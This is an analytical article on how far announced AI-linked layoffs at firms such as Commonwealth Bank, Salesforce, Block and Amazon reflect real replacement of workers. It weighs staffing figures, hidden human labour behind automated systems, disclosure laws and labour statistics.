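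The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, complaining that the bank would not be open about call volumes. In August the bank withdrew the cuts. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes the bank as saying that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles "were not redundant". The bank also confirmed to Information Age that the decision had been wrong. Its statement gave no call count, so the evidence that volumes were rising still comes from the union. But the union's claims about overtime and team leaders answering phones are specific, and the bank could easily have disproved them with its own records if they were false.

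### Salesforce

Benioff said he had cut support from 9,000 "heads" to about 5,000, a fall of 44%. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* reports that he also said AI agents had held about 1.5 million conversations with customers, while people had held another 1.5 million. It sounds as though agents had taken half the work, so about half the staff could go.

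The company's other figures don't fit that. Salesforce says on its website that its support team receives around two million requests a year. Agentforce had been on the help site for less than a year when Benioff spoke, so the 1.5 million conversations people handled in that time work out to roughly the same annual rate. People therefore seem to have been answering about as many requests as usual, and the agents' 1.5 million were in addition to those. VentureBeat reported in mid-2025 that support cases had fallen by only 5% since the launch.

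A likely explanation is that many of the agents' conversations replaced reading help articles. The help site has more than 60 million visits a year, and a customer who once searched its articles can now ask Agentforce instead. That moves work from C to A. This may be better for the customer, but it does not free a support engineer, because no engineer was answering those questions before.

With 5% fewer cases and 44% fewer people, each remaining employee would have to close about 70% more cases. Better tools might account for part of that. The figure of 9,000 may also include many people who didn't spend their days on cases, since two million requests among 9,000 people is less than one per person per working day. The published numbers aren't enough to determine how much each of these explains.

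The 4,000 people are no easier to trace than the work. Before the cut, Benioff forecast that about half of the 9,000 support agents could move to other roles (Martin, *Half of Salesforce’s 9,000 Customer Support Agents Could be “Redeployed”, Says Marc*). The reported numbers of actual moves are much smaller, and VentureBeat put the figure at 500 engineers. In a statement quoted in KTVU's *Salesforce cut 4,000 jobs due to AI, CEO Marc Benioff says*, the company said that it had redeployed "hundreds" and no longer needed to fill support vacancies, and that Agentforce had reduced the number of cases.

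In February 2026 Salesforce denied that it had laid off 4,000 employees or replaced 4,000 roles with AI. *Salesforce disputes reports it cut 4,000 roles over AI* (Bacudo, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who attributed the change to redeployment, unfilled vacancies and natural attrition over some months. If 500 people moved and nobody was laid off, about 3,500 (39% of the original team) must have left by choice. At an attrition rate of 15% a year, a team of 9,000 would lose 1,350. Either people left unusually fast, or many more moved than the company has said, or Benioff's two round numbers were for different groups.

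A post left empty because an agent has reduced the work is a case of substitution even if no one is dismissed. The statement to KTVU describes this, so we can't conclude that agents replaced nobody. It is unclear how many of the 4,000 posts this applies to, but a 5% fall in cases would justify removing about 450.

Agentforce has also created work for people. In an account of its workforce, Salesforce says that the team evaluating the agent's answers needed to double in size, and that the team's manager looked for recruits among the support engineers. Those recruits no longer answer customers, but their hours are part of the agent's cost, and a count of support staff would not include them.

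Some work has gone to ordinary software. According to Bacudo, critics described a home security company whose Agentforce system sometimes failed to send customers a satisfaction survey. Salesforce and the security company replaced that step with a fixed rule that sends the survey automatically. Holmes and McLaughlin, in *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined*, had reported growing doubts inside Salesforce. The company replied that its confidence had increased and that fixed rules were a normal part of the design.

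In August, Salesforce announced its third round of job cuts of 2026, covering 133 posts in Washington state and California. *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Washington roles included technical-support engineers and that the official filings did not mention AI. The notice for the 59 Washington jobs states that they were not lost to relocation or contracting out. This rules out one possible destination for the work, which few announcements are specific enough to do.

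### Workers the customer cannot see

At Klarna and Salesforce, people openly answered customers alongside the AI, while in other services people have worked behind systems that looked automatic to users.

Presto Automation sold American fast-food chains a voice system that took drive-through orders. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto had misled investors about the system. Presto did not disclose that, for a time, the units it had installed used another company's speech recognition. It later installed its own technology and claimed that this removed the need for people to take orders, but the SEC found that the vast majority of those orders had needed human help. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine after considering the company's cooperation and poor finances.

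Much of that help came from workers far from the restaurant, who listened in and corrected or entered orders. A restaurant manager could truthfully have reported that the staff rarely touched the system, because the labour had moved from the restaurant's payroll to the supplier's. A claim that a system runs "without staff intervention" is therefore of very little use until the company says whose staff it means.

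Amazon's Just Walk Out shops are a more disputed case. Cameras and sensors record what shoppers take, and Amazon charges them after they leave, without a till. The Information reported that Amazon relied on more than 1,000 people in India to review and label video, and that about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022 had needed human review. The story spread in April 2024, when Amazon was removing the system from its larger US grocery shops. People often retold it as a claim that workers in India had been watching shoppers live and adding up their baskets.

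Amazon rejected that account and disputed the figure of 700 in 1,000. It said that nobody watched shoppers live, that reviewers mainly labeled video to train the system, and that they checked only the small minority of visits where the system could not reliably identify the purchases.

Labelling and checking should be counted separately. Someone who labels last month's video is helping to build a later version of the system, and the shop could operate tomorrow without her, whereas someone who decides whether a shopper took one yoghurt or two is completing a current sale. Amazon acknowledged both kinds of work, so the dispute is about how much checking there was. The Information's figure came from a source inside the project, and Amazon gave no number for its "small minority", so outsiders can't tell how many sales the system completed by itself.

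### Records to ask for

Most of these questions would have quick answers in records that a large support department keeps anyway. An employee representative, an investor or a journalist could ask for the following:

- Requests received each month by chat, telephone and email, for a year on either side of the cut, with repeat contacts marked. At Commonwealth Bank the call counts alone could have settled the argument.
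- How each of the agent's conversations ended, with the company's definition of "resolved" and the number that customers confirmed.
- Hours worked on support by the company's own staff, including overtime and people borrowed from other departments.
- Hours bought from outside firms, by country. This should cover the AI supplier's own workers if they correct or complete the system's output.
- Waiting times, unanswered calls and the size of the backlog, which show work that nobody is doing.
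- The job titles of the people who left the team, and whether each was dismissed, resigned or moved.
- The calculation behind any FTE or savings figure, with the number of cases one person used to close, the period covered, and the cost of the AI.

A company that refuses to share most of this may still agree to give the total human hours per request, including outsourced work, before and after the cut. Moving people between payrolls does not change that figure. It can fall because customers have given up or because their questions have become easier, so interpreting it also requires the number of unanswered calls and repeat contacts.

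## Testing the other reasons for a cut

The third step is to ask whether the company would have made the cut without AI. The answer is usually a rough estimate of the share of jobs it would have cut anyway.

Suppose the online shop grew from 40 staff to 100 during the pandemic while its sales rose by half. At its old ratio of staff to sales, it would need 60 staff. It now cuts 40 jobs and attributes the cuts to its refund agent, but only six of the 40 people worked on refunds. The earlier hiring could explain all 40 cuts, of which the agent can directly explain six at most.

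### Six rival causes

| Rival cause | Sign that it applies |
|---|---|
| Earlier overhiring | Headcount has grown faster than revenue since 2019, and the cut brings the ratio back down |
| Falling margins or demand | Profit, orders or customer numbers fell in the quarters before the cut |
| Spending on data centres | Capital spending is rising faster than the cash coming in, and the cuts reach teams that hardly use agents |
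| A closed product line | The losses cluster in one product or division |
| Work moved to cheaper countries | The company advertises the same job titles abroad, or pays more to contractors |
| Pressure from investors | The shares have lagged, or management promised higher margins before the cut |

The comparison starts in 2019 because many technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, when demand for online services jumped. A closed product line is often the easiest cause to spot. For example, Meta's cut of about 1,000 jobs in January 2026 was in its metaverse division, according to the Financial Times analysis carried by The Irish Times.

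A company may show several of these signs and still have replaced people with agents, because the signs establish only that it had another reason to cut. A plan for job cuts that existed before anyone mentioned AI helps to show how much that reason mattered. So does a list of the jobs cut, because agents should reduce jobs mainly where they are used, whereas general cost-cutting spreads the losses more widely.

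### Block

Block runs the payment services Square, for shops, and Cash App, for consumers. On 26 February 2026 it announced that it would cut about 4,000 of its more than 10,000 employees. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, chief executive Jack Dorsey wrote that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company". He said Block was already seeing the change internally and that a much smaller team using Block's tools could do more and do it better.

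Overhiring is the obvious rival explanation. Block's headcount rose from 4,000 at the end of 2019 to almost 13,000 at the end of 2023, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Futurism's *Block Bloat*. Fortune (2026) reported that Dorsey acknowledged overhiring during the pandemic. But Block looks less overstaffed relative to its gross profit (revenue minus direct costs), which grew more than fivefold, from about $1.9 billion in 2019 to about $10.4 billion in 2025. Before the cut, headcount was about two and a half times its 2019 level. This comparison makes Block look somewhat leaner than it was, since part of the newer profit comes from lending, and a lender can make bigger loans without hiring many more people.

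Block had also been cutting jobs for some time. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) describes a restructuring that began in 2024 as the shares lagged, with rolling job losses often tied to annual performance reviews. Less than three weeks before Block announced the 4,000 cuts, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported in *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* that the company was warning hundreds of employees that their jobs might be cut. Ten percent of the staff is about 1,000 people, so if Block would have made those cuts anyway, they account for up to a quarter of the 4,000. The tools can't have improved enough in under three weeks to explain the rest, so management was probably already preparing the larger cut, or decided to go further for other reasons.

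Former employees doubted Dorsey's explanation. Aaron Zamost, Block's head of communications from 2015 to 2020, suggested in a New York Times article quoted by Gizmodo that Dorsey wanted to prove his AI credentials. Former colleagues had told Zamost that Block had shrunk its policy team and eliminated diversity and inclusion roles, which he took as ordinary cost management. HRD's *Inside Block's major lay-off* reports that current and former staff insisted AI could not replace the thousands who had left. One of them, Naoko Takeda, called the situation "nothing short of dystopian" and said that Block had told staff to use AI as much as possible.

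Zamost's objection is the more useful one because he names particular jobs, and a coding agent does not do the work of a policy team. However, he had left Block six years earlier, and the teams he names may be a small part of the 4,000. Employees know their own tasks well but see only part of a company, and people who have just lost colleagues have reason to be angry. A breakdown of the cut by job title would be better evidence than any of these accounts.

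Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, made the best case for the company's account. "I don't think this is about bloat," she told Fortune (2026), saying the aim was to give teams powerful tools to work more efficiently. She said the leadership had weighed several smaller cuts against one "bold, decisive" restructuring, and chose the restructuring to align Block with where she and Dorsey believed the world was heading. Block may well have had good tools in February, but its leaders set the size of the cut at least partly by what they expected the tools to do later.

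#### Block's results since the cut

Block gave its first evidence in May, in a shareholder letter attached to its *Form 8-K* (2026). By mid-April, the average engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to production code as in January. Cutting engineers would raise this average even if agents did nothing, as long as the remaining engineers kept up the old total. If Block cut 40% of its engineers, as it did with the rest of its staff, the remaining 60% would each have to make 1.67 times as many changes to match the old total. A ratio of 2.5 would then mean that the total had risen by about half.

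That would be a real gain, and it supports Dorsey better than anything he said in February. But counting code changes is an imprecise way to measure work, because an agent can split one piece of work into several changes. Block also reported that Builderbot, its own coding agent, made 15% of production code changes almost by itself, with a person deciding only whether to release them. Most of the work still involved an engineer before that decision.

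Block's finances have held up. In the third quarter, gross profit rose 22% to about $3.2 billion, and adjusted operating income, which leaves out some unusual costs, rose to $923 million from $480 million a year earlier. But losses on loans and other customer debts grew by 65.6% to $601.7 million, according to *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026). A Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), took the results, including an 11% fall in product development spending to $636 million, as a sign that AI and automation were making up for the departed staff.

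The numbers allow a rough check of that reading:

- Gross profit rose by about $580 million.
- Customer debt losses rose by about $240 million, which leaves a gain of $340 million.
- Adjusted operating income rose by $443 million, so lower costs elsewhere contributed about $100 million.
- Product development accounts for nearly $80 million of those savings.

By this calculation, less than a quarter of the improvement came from lower costs. The payroll savings may have been larger but partly offset by higher spending elsewhere. Still, growth accounted for most of the improvement, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributed the rise in profit almost entirely to Cash App's lending.

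Block's accounts show no obvious harm from losing two fifths of its staff. That fits Dorsey's explanation, but it fits overhiring equally well, because an overstaffed company could also lose employees without obvious harm. AI probably made the cut larger and earlier, but there is little evidence that agents were already doing the work of 4,000 people in February.

### Amazon

Amazon gave the opposite explanation for a bigger cut. In October 2025 it announced 14,000 corporate job losses. Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) reports that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors the decision was not mainly about money and was "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least". He gave culture as the reason, then talked about how fast the company had grown. McGraw Hill's *Amazon Layoffs* (2026) reports that the corporate cuts had reached 30,000 by early 2026.

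Entrepreneur's *Amazon CEO Reveals the Real Reason Behind the Company’s 14,000 Job Cuts* reports that Amazon grew from 798,000 employees in 2019 to about 1.5 million in June 2025. That growth is weak evidence of overhiring among managers, because most employees work outside the corporate offices, many in warehouses. The relevant group is the corporate staff of about 350,000. The 14,000 job cuts were 4% of that group, and the full 30,000 were nearly 9%.

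The choice of which jobs to cut is better evidence for Jassy's explanation. AfroTech reported that the cuts largely affected middle management, as one would expect if Amazon wanted fewer layers between its executives and the people doing the work. The rival explanation is that Amazon wanted to save money. It spends billions of dollars a year on data centres, and Jassy's statement rules out a financial motive only if readers take him at his word.

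His "not right now" also leaves open that AI could be a reason for cuts later. Four months before the cut, he wrote in a memo that advances in AI were making the company more efficient. Amazon may have removed managers for the reason he gave and still hope to use agents instead of replacing them. The 14,000 job cuts are no evidence that agents had taken over work at Amazon, and his denial, like others, is very weak evidence that they hadn't.

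### Whether naming AI pleases investors

Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened on the day after its announcement, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). Block had published its annual results in the same letter, which may explain some of the rise that many people attributed to replacing staff with AI. Good results can move Block's shares a long way without a mass layoff. On 4 November, the day after Block reported its third quarter and raised its profit forecast, the shares gained 15.3%, according to the Slovak site SmartArena's *Block* (2026).

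The Financial Times looked at a wider set of companies in August 2026 and found that fewer than half of the AI-linked job cuts announced in the past year had lifted the company's share price the following day. Over the 30 trading days after an announcement, shares in companies that cited AI did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies.

Neither number shows that naming AI hurts a company. Roughly half of all shares rise on an ordinary day, so the first result suggests only that share prices got no general boost. The second may reflect the kind of company involved, since many were software firms whose shares were already falling in the AI sell-off. A similar firm that cut no jobs might have trailed the index by as much. A fairer test would compare these companies with others in the same business that cut jobs without mentioning AI.

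The analysis weakens one argument that companies are AI washing, which is that naming AI raises their share price. Executives could still name AI in the hope of a rise. Carl-Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Financial Times that he believed many companies had announced cuts to "impress" investors, which is a claim about what executives hoped for. They choose their words before they see how the share price responds, and they probably remember Block's jump better than the announcements that brought no gain.

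Even if shares do poorly on average after companies attribute job cuts to AI, an executive may still be tempted to blame AI when the real reason would hurt the share price more. In a hypothetical case, admitting that weak sales caused the cuts might lower the share price by 15%, while blaming AI might lower it by 10%.

### What companies tell different audiences

Executives take more care with some audiences than with others. They can speculate in a press interview, but on an earnings call, analysts ask follow-up questions and a false statement can lead to a shareholder lawsuit. Lawyers review securities filings line by line. A layoff notice goes to a government office and usually gives the number of jobs, the place and the date.

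Block gave two reasons for its job cuts on the same day. Dorsey's letter credited AI, but the section on the cuts in the company's formal filing, *Form 8-K* (2026), described a plan to "better align our organizational structure with our operating model and strategic priorities" and did not mention AI. Further down, *Form 8-K* lists risks to "the expected benefits of artificial intelligence tools" in a standard warning that results may differ from expectations. Block "furnished" the letter as an attachment to the filing, a legal category that carries less liability for misleading statements than the filing itself.

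The filing's formal wording adds no support to the explanation in Dorsey's letter, but it doesn't show that the letter hid the real reason either. A phrase about operating models and priorities fits almost any reason for a cut, including Dorsey's. The rules don't prevent a company from naming AI in a filing, and Oracle did so in its annual report.

#### New York's checkbox

US employers planning a large layoff must usually give advance notice under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act or a state version of it. In March 2025, New York added a question to its notice form asking whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that answers yes must name the technology. In a little more than a year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review.

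Chance doesn't explain why none of the 160 companies ticked the box. If each had even a 5% probability of ticking it, the odds of all 160 leaving it blank would be about one in 3,700. Either automation almost never contributed to these layoffs, or employers don't report it when it does. The first explanation is harder to believe because automation only had to have "contributed" to a layoff for the box to apply.

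Some companies can credit AI for job cuts in public and honestly leave the box on New York's layoff form blank. Their AI-related layoffs may all be outside New York, or they may have cut jobs to pay for data centres, which the question doesn't cover. Jobs that disappear as people leave aren't reported on the form at all. But employers who are unsure whether AI was a reason also have little incentive to tick the box. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), said "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until there is clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

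The blank forms are therefore poor evidence that AI is not eliminating jobs. They cast more doubt on a company that boasted of replacing staff in New York with AI and then left the box empty, because one of its two statements is probably wrong.

#### Newer reporting laws

Since October 2026, Connecticut has similarly required employers to state in their WARN notices whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. California's version, SB 951, takes effect in July 2027. It covers mass layoffs, relocations and terminations caused by AI or other automated technology, and the state will publish a summary every quarter. According to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, by the law firm Littler, the law does not change the penalties or the size of layoff that triggers a notice. Employers will still decide what caused a cut, so California could also end up with notices that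 don't attribute any cuts to AI.

The AI Labor Information Act, which New York's legislature passed in 2026, would require much more disclosure. Listed companies, and businesses with more than 50 employees, would have to report every year on how AI had affected their workers. The reports would include employees displaced, hours cut, jobs created and vacancies left unfilled because of AI, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Counting unfilled vacancies would catch cases like Salesforce's support team, where the company denied any mass layoff. Employers would also have to describe human oversight of their AI systems, which no layoff notice covers. In late August the bill's sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it.

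Senators from both parties have proposed that companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, and a House version followed in June 2026.

### The argument over AI washing

Most people in this argument think that AI caused some of the cuts attributed to it but not others. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said there is some AI washing and some real displacement. OpenAI sells agents and gains when customers believe agents can replace staff, so his admission of AI washing is stronger evidence than his claim of displacement.

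Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, argues that large companies were badly overstaffed long before agents arrived, and that AI has given them an excuse to cut jobs. This explains why companies can cut deeply and keep operating. It explains the timing less well, since an overstaffed company could have cut in 2023, and many did. Investors in AI also have a reason to play down job losses caused by AI, because such losses invite regulation.

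Frey told the Financial Times that he had not seen "any compelling evidence" that these firms were automating a lot of work. His objection is strong because such evidence should be easy to produce. A company whose agents had taken over the work of a thousand people would have records of the tasks, and publishing them would impress investors far more than a letter about the future. Some companies may keep these records private to avoid helping competitors, but that is a weak explanation for nearly all of them doing so.

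Executives such as Dorsey and Ahuja can reply that Frey is looking for the wrong thing. If good AI tools let ten engineers do the work that fifteen did before, the company needs five fewer people, though no agent has taken over any one person's job. AI caused those five cuts, but a record of which tasks passed from people to agents would show little of its effect.

The reply is a good one, and it means different evidence is needed. If tools made the smaller team possible, output per person should have risen before the cut, and by more in the teams that used the tools heavily than in those that didn't. Block compared January with mid-April, and its layoff fell between those dates, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of having fewer engineers. Team-by-team figures for the six months before February, counting finished products instead of code changes, would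 isolate the effect of the tools much better.

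## What layoff counts and labour statistics can show

The fourth step is to make a starting estimate of how often people lose their jobs because of AI, before looking closely at one company. Readers can base this estimate on national figures if they know what each one measures. The figure news reports quote most often is a count of the reasons employers give for their own cuts.

### Counting announcements

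Each month Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts announced by US-based employers and sorts them by the employer's stated reason. *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*, in the trade publication Human Resources Director (2026), warns that nobody has verified these reasons and that some announced cuts never happen. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, described research on such "phantom layoffs" to Lichtenberg (2026) in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*.

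Employers had named AI in 112,713 job cuts by the end of July 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The monthly count rose from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November. The August to October row below is the difference between published totals.

| Period | Cuts naming AI | All announced cuts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 5% |
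| January to July 2026 | 112,713 | 477,033 | 24% |
| August to October 2026 | 8,688 | 140,156 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

A handful of companies could account for nearly all of the 20,992 job cuts that Challenger attributed to AI in November. The seventeenfold rise from October does not reflect an equal improvement in agents. Procter & Gamble's plan for 2030 would cut up to about 15,600 jobs, and the company named AI among its reasons. Challenger probably counted the whole plan in November. If it put all of those cuts under AI, they make up about three quarters of the month's AI total, and without them AI's share of November's cuts would be 9%. Insurers announced another 5,711 cuts, a record for the industry, and Allstate cited AI for its part of them.

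Averages over several months are more informative than single-month figures. Employers cited AI for about 16,100 cuts a month from January to July, but only about 7,400 a month from August to November, even including Procter & Gamble's cuts.

AI's share of total job cuts can also be misleading. It more than quadrupled between 2025 and 2026, while the number of cuts attributed to AI grew 2.6-fold. The share grew faster because cuts for all other reasons fell by half. More than half of the fall in total cuts came from government, where Blumenfeld reports that cuts fell 92%.

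The count leaves out most job losses. Lichtenberg's article cites an estimate by the research firm Oxford Economics that 1.5 to 1.8 million US workers lose their jobs in any given month. Challenger's announced cuts for 2026 average about 63,000 a month, or roughly 4% of that, and the cuts attributed to AI are less than 1%. The 21% is a share of a small group of cuts, presumably those large enough to make the news.

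Layoffs.fyi, a website that tracks job losses in technology, uses a different definition. Its *AI Layoffs Tracker* (Lee) includes any technology layoff that the company or the press attributed to AI, whether the company cut the jobs to replace people, to pay for AI, or because AI had disrupted its market. Atlassian's cut qualifies because the company said the savings would fund AI investment. Oracle's would qualify on press reports alone, and Autodesk's might too, despite its chief executive's denial. Procter & Gamble and Allstate are not technology companies, so their cuts fall outside the definition. Adding the two totals together would count some layoffs twice, and they differ too much for either to confirm the other.

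### Looking for an effect across the economy

Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, look for AI's effects without relying on employers' explanations. They track whether the occupational mix, the share of workers in each type of job, has changed unusually fast since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They also track how long people from AI-exposed occupations stay unemployed. An occupation is exposed if AI can do many of its tasks.

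*If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in February that neither measure showed a major disruption. In August, a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times described a later analysis by the Lab, which found that layoffs in the US information sector had been rising since December 2025. The Lab could not link the rise directly to AI. It found little difference in wages, job growth or hiring between occupations exposed to AI and other occupations.

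A test of the whole occupational mix can detect only large changes. Suppose call-centre workers make up 2% of a workforce and a tenth of them lose their jobs to AI agents. That would be a serious loss for call centres, but it would affect only one in 500 of all workers, and ordinary movement between jobs could easily hide it.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but more than 90% of executives said it had not affected their firm's employment over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected labour productivity. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

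The 0.7% reduction that executives expected over three years would be seven jobs at a firm with 1,000 employees. They expected about two thirds of it to come from hiring fewer people, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), so perhaps two of the seven jobs would go in some other way, such as dismissal. US executives expected a larger reduction of 1.2%, but US employees, answering the same question, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

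The Atlanta Federal Reserve, a regional branch of the US central bank, is often cited for a similar result. *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) refers to an Atlanta Fed study in which about 90% of executives reported no productivity gain so far. The Atlanta Fed helped to run the four-country survey, so this is very probably the same finding rather than separate evidence.

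*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate survey of 734 US financial executives, conducted with Atlanta Fed researchers near the end of 2025. Half said that AI would replace no roles at their company, while 44% described at least some replacement. Weighted to represent the US economy, their answers implied that AI would remove about 502,000 jobs in 2026 (95% confidence interval 262,000 to 741,000), or less than 0.4% of the workforce. Large companies expected to shrink because of AI and small ones expected to grow slightly.

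These executives did report productivity gains. The changes in revenue and employment they credited to AI implied a rise of about 0.6% in revenue per worker in 2025. An average gain that small could occur even if most firms saw no gain.

Executives know their own firms better than outside researchers do, but they may not know how a team would have grown without AI. Some of their motives for crediting or denying AI in an announcement also apply in a survey, though probably less strongly, because the researchers publish only combined results.

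### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records give the clearest sign of an effect. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records for individual workers, up to September 2025, from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable.

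Because the comparison is relative, part of the 16% could come from growth in the less exposed jobs. The researchers also controlled for shocks to each firm. Otherwise, if a software company lost customers and stopped hiring young programmers, the drop would look like an effect of AI. The decline remained when they left out technology companies. It was concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do tasks by itself rather than assist a person, as one would expect if AI were the cause. Still, the payroll records do not show why any job disappeared.

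In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used newer data, from the US government's monthly household survey for June to August 2026, and reached a less worrying result. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate had not increased significantly from earlier years either.

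The two studies can both be right because they measure different outcomes. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop because she cannot find programming work reduces the number of young programmers but is not unemployed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, supports this explanation. Among graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu's average also covers all recent graduates, including those whose degrees lead to jobs with little exposure to AI.

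### Companies that use AI and hire more

Some of the heaviest users of AI have been adding staff. Ramp, which handles corporate spending, linked its customers' spending records to workforce data from Revelio Labs for more than 21,000 US firms. In *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, reports that headcount grew by 10.2%, and entry-level headcount by 12%, in the two years after a firm adopted AI intensively. Firms that spent less on AI showed no significant change.

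Fast-growing firms are more likely to adopt AI, so employment could grow faster at adopters even if AI created no jobs. TechRepublic's *Data From 21,000 Firms Reveals* explains that the researchers tried to account for this by comparing early adopters with firms in the same sector that adopted later. The comparison helps, but a firm may also choose to adopt AI just when it is preparing to expand. According to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*, the study covered only white-collar workers, almost all of the gains were at technology firms, and the researchers described the result as a correlation.

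The threshold for "intensive" use was also low. Ramp put a firm in this group if its early spending per employee was in the top third, which required only about $30 per employee a month. Few firms spending that amount would resemble Cloudflare, which runs thousands of agent sessions a day.

European evidence is similar. Economists at the European Central Bank found that companies using AI on a large scale were 4% more likely to be hiring than others, Tom's Hardware reports. But a company can grow while replacing people with AI. If it dismisses 50 support workers and hires 80 engineers, its headcount rises by 30.

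### How these findings fit together

The studies seem to conflict mainly because companies can reduce jobs by hiring less, which layoff counts don't capture. The Dallas Fed found that employment of young people in exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer were moving into work from outside the workforce, such as from education, rather than because of layoffs. Unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026, Cleveland Fed) attributes this to people taking longer to find work, not losing jobs faster.

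Kaymak's result seems to conflict with the Yale Budget Lab's February finding that people from exposed occupations were not staying unemployed for longer. Kaymak's study came nine months later and examined movements into and out of unemployment, so the newer data or the different method could explain the disagreement. The Lab's executive director, Martha Gimbel, had told Rogelberg that longer unemployment among exposed workers was one of the signs she would expect if AI were changing the job market. Kaymak's result is therefore a reason to take that possibility more seriously than the Lab's finding suggested.

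The same job loss can appear in one set of figures and be missing from another:

| What the company does | Layoff count | US payroll records | US unemployment figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces a cut, names AI and dismisses staff | Appears under AI | Appear as lower employment | Include those still looking for work |
| Leaves vacancies unfilled | Missing | Appear as lower employment | May include people searching for longer |
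| Ends a contract with a call centre abroad | Usually missing | Missing | Missing |
| Announces cuts to be made by 2030 | Appears at once | No change until people leave | No change until people leave |

A large change in a small group may also have little effect on an average. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovickova and Macaluso, 2026) found that the rate at which unemployed Americans find jobs fell most for people with steady work histories in highly exposed occupations, but there were too few of them to explain the national decline. Workers in less exposed occupations accounted for about half of the national decline.

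The surveys of executives are also out of date. They ended by January 2026, and their questions about the past three years covered a period when most companies had barely begun using agents. Employers have named AI in more job cuts since then than in the previous three years combined.

The survey forecasts and the layoff count are closer than they look. The executives whom Baslandze and colleagues surveyed expected AI to remove about 502,000 US jobs in 2026. If a third of those losses were dismissals, as the four-country survey implies, employers would dismiss about 167,000 people. Challenger had counted 142,393 AI-related cuts by November. The match is partly luck, since the surveys covered different countries and periods and the estimate has a wide margin of error. Still, an economy could lose half a million jobs to AI in a year while employers announced fewer than 150,000 AI-related cuts.

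The latest official figures fit an economy in which companies are hiring and dismissing few people. US employers shed 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4%. In July, first-time claims for unemployment benefits had reached their lowest weekly level since 1969. The 6,000 is a net change, and millions of people start and leave jobs every month, so comparing it with Challenger's 20,992 can't show that AI caused the whole decline.

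### The productivity test

In January 2026, Oxford Economics reasoned that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should be growing faster, because fewer people would be producing the same output. That growth generally hadn't sped up, so Oxford Economics concluded that companies were not replacing many workers with AI.

The size of the expected effect is easy to calculate. If agents replace a share *s* of all workers and total output stays the same, output per worker rises by

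s / (1 − s)

Replacing a tenth of the workforce would raise national productivity by 11%, which would be obvious in the data. Replacing 502,000 US workers would raise it by about 0.4%. If agents had actually replaced everyone in Challenger's AI total for 2026, the rise would be about 0.1%. National productivity growth varies by more than that from year to year for many reasons, so productivity data can rule out mass replacement but cannot detect replacement on the scale that companies have announced.

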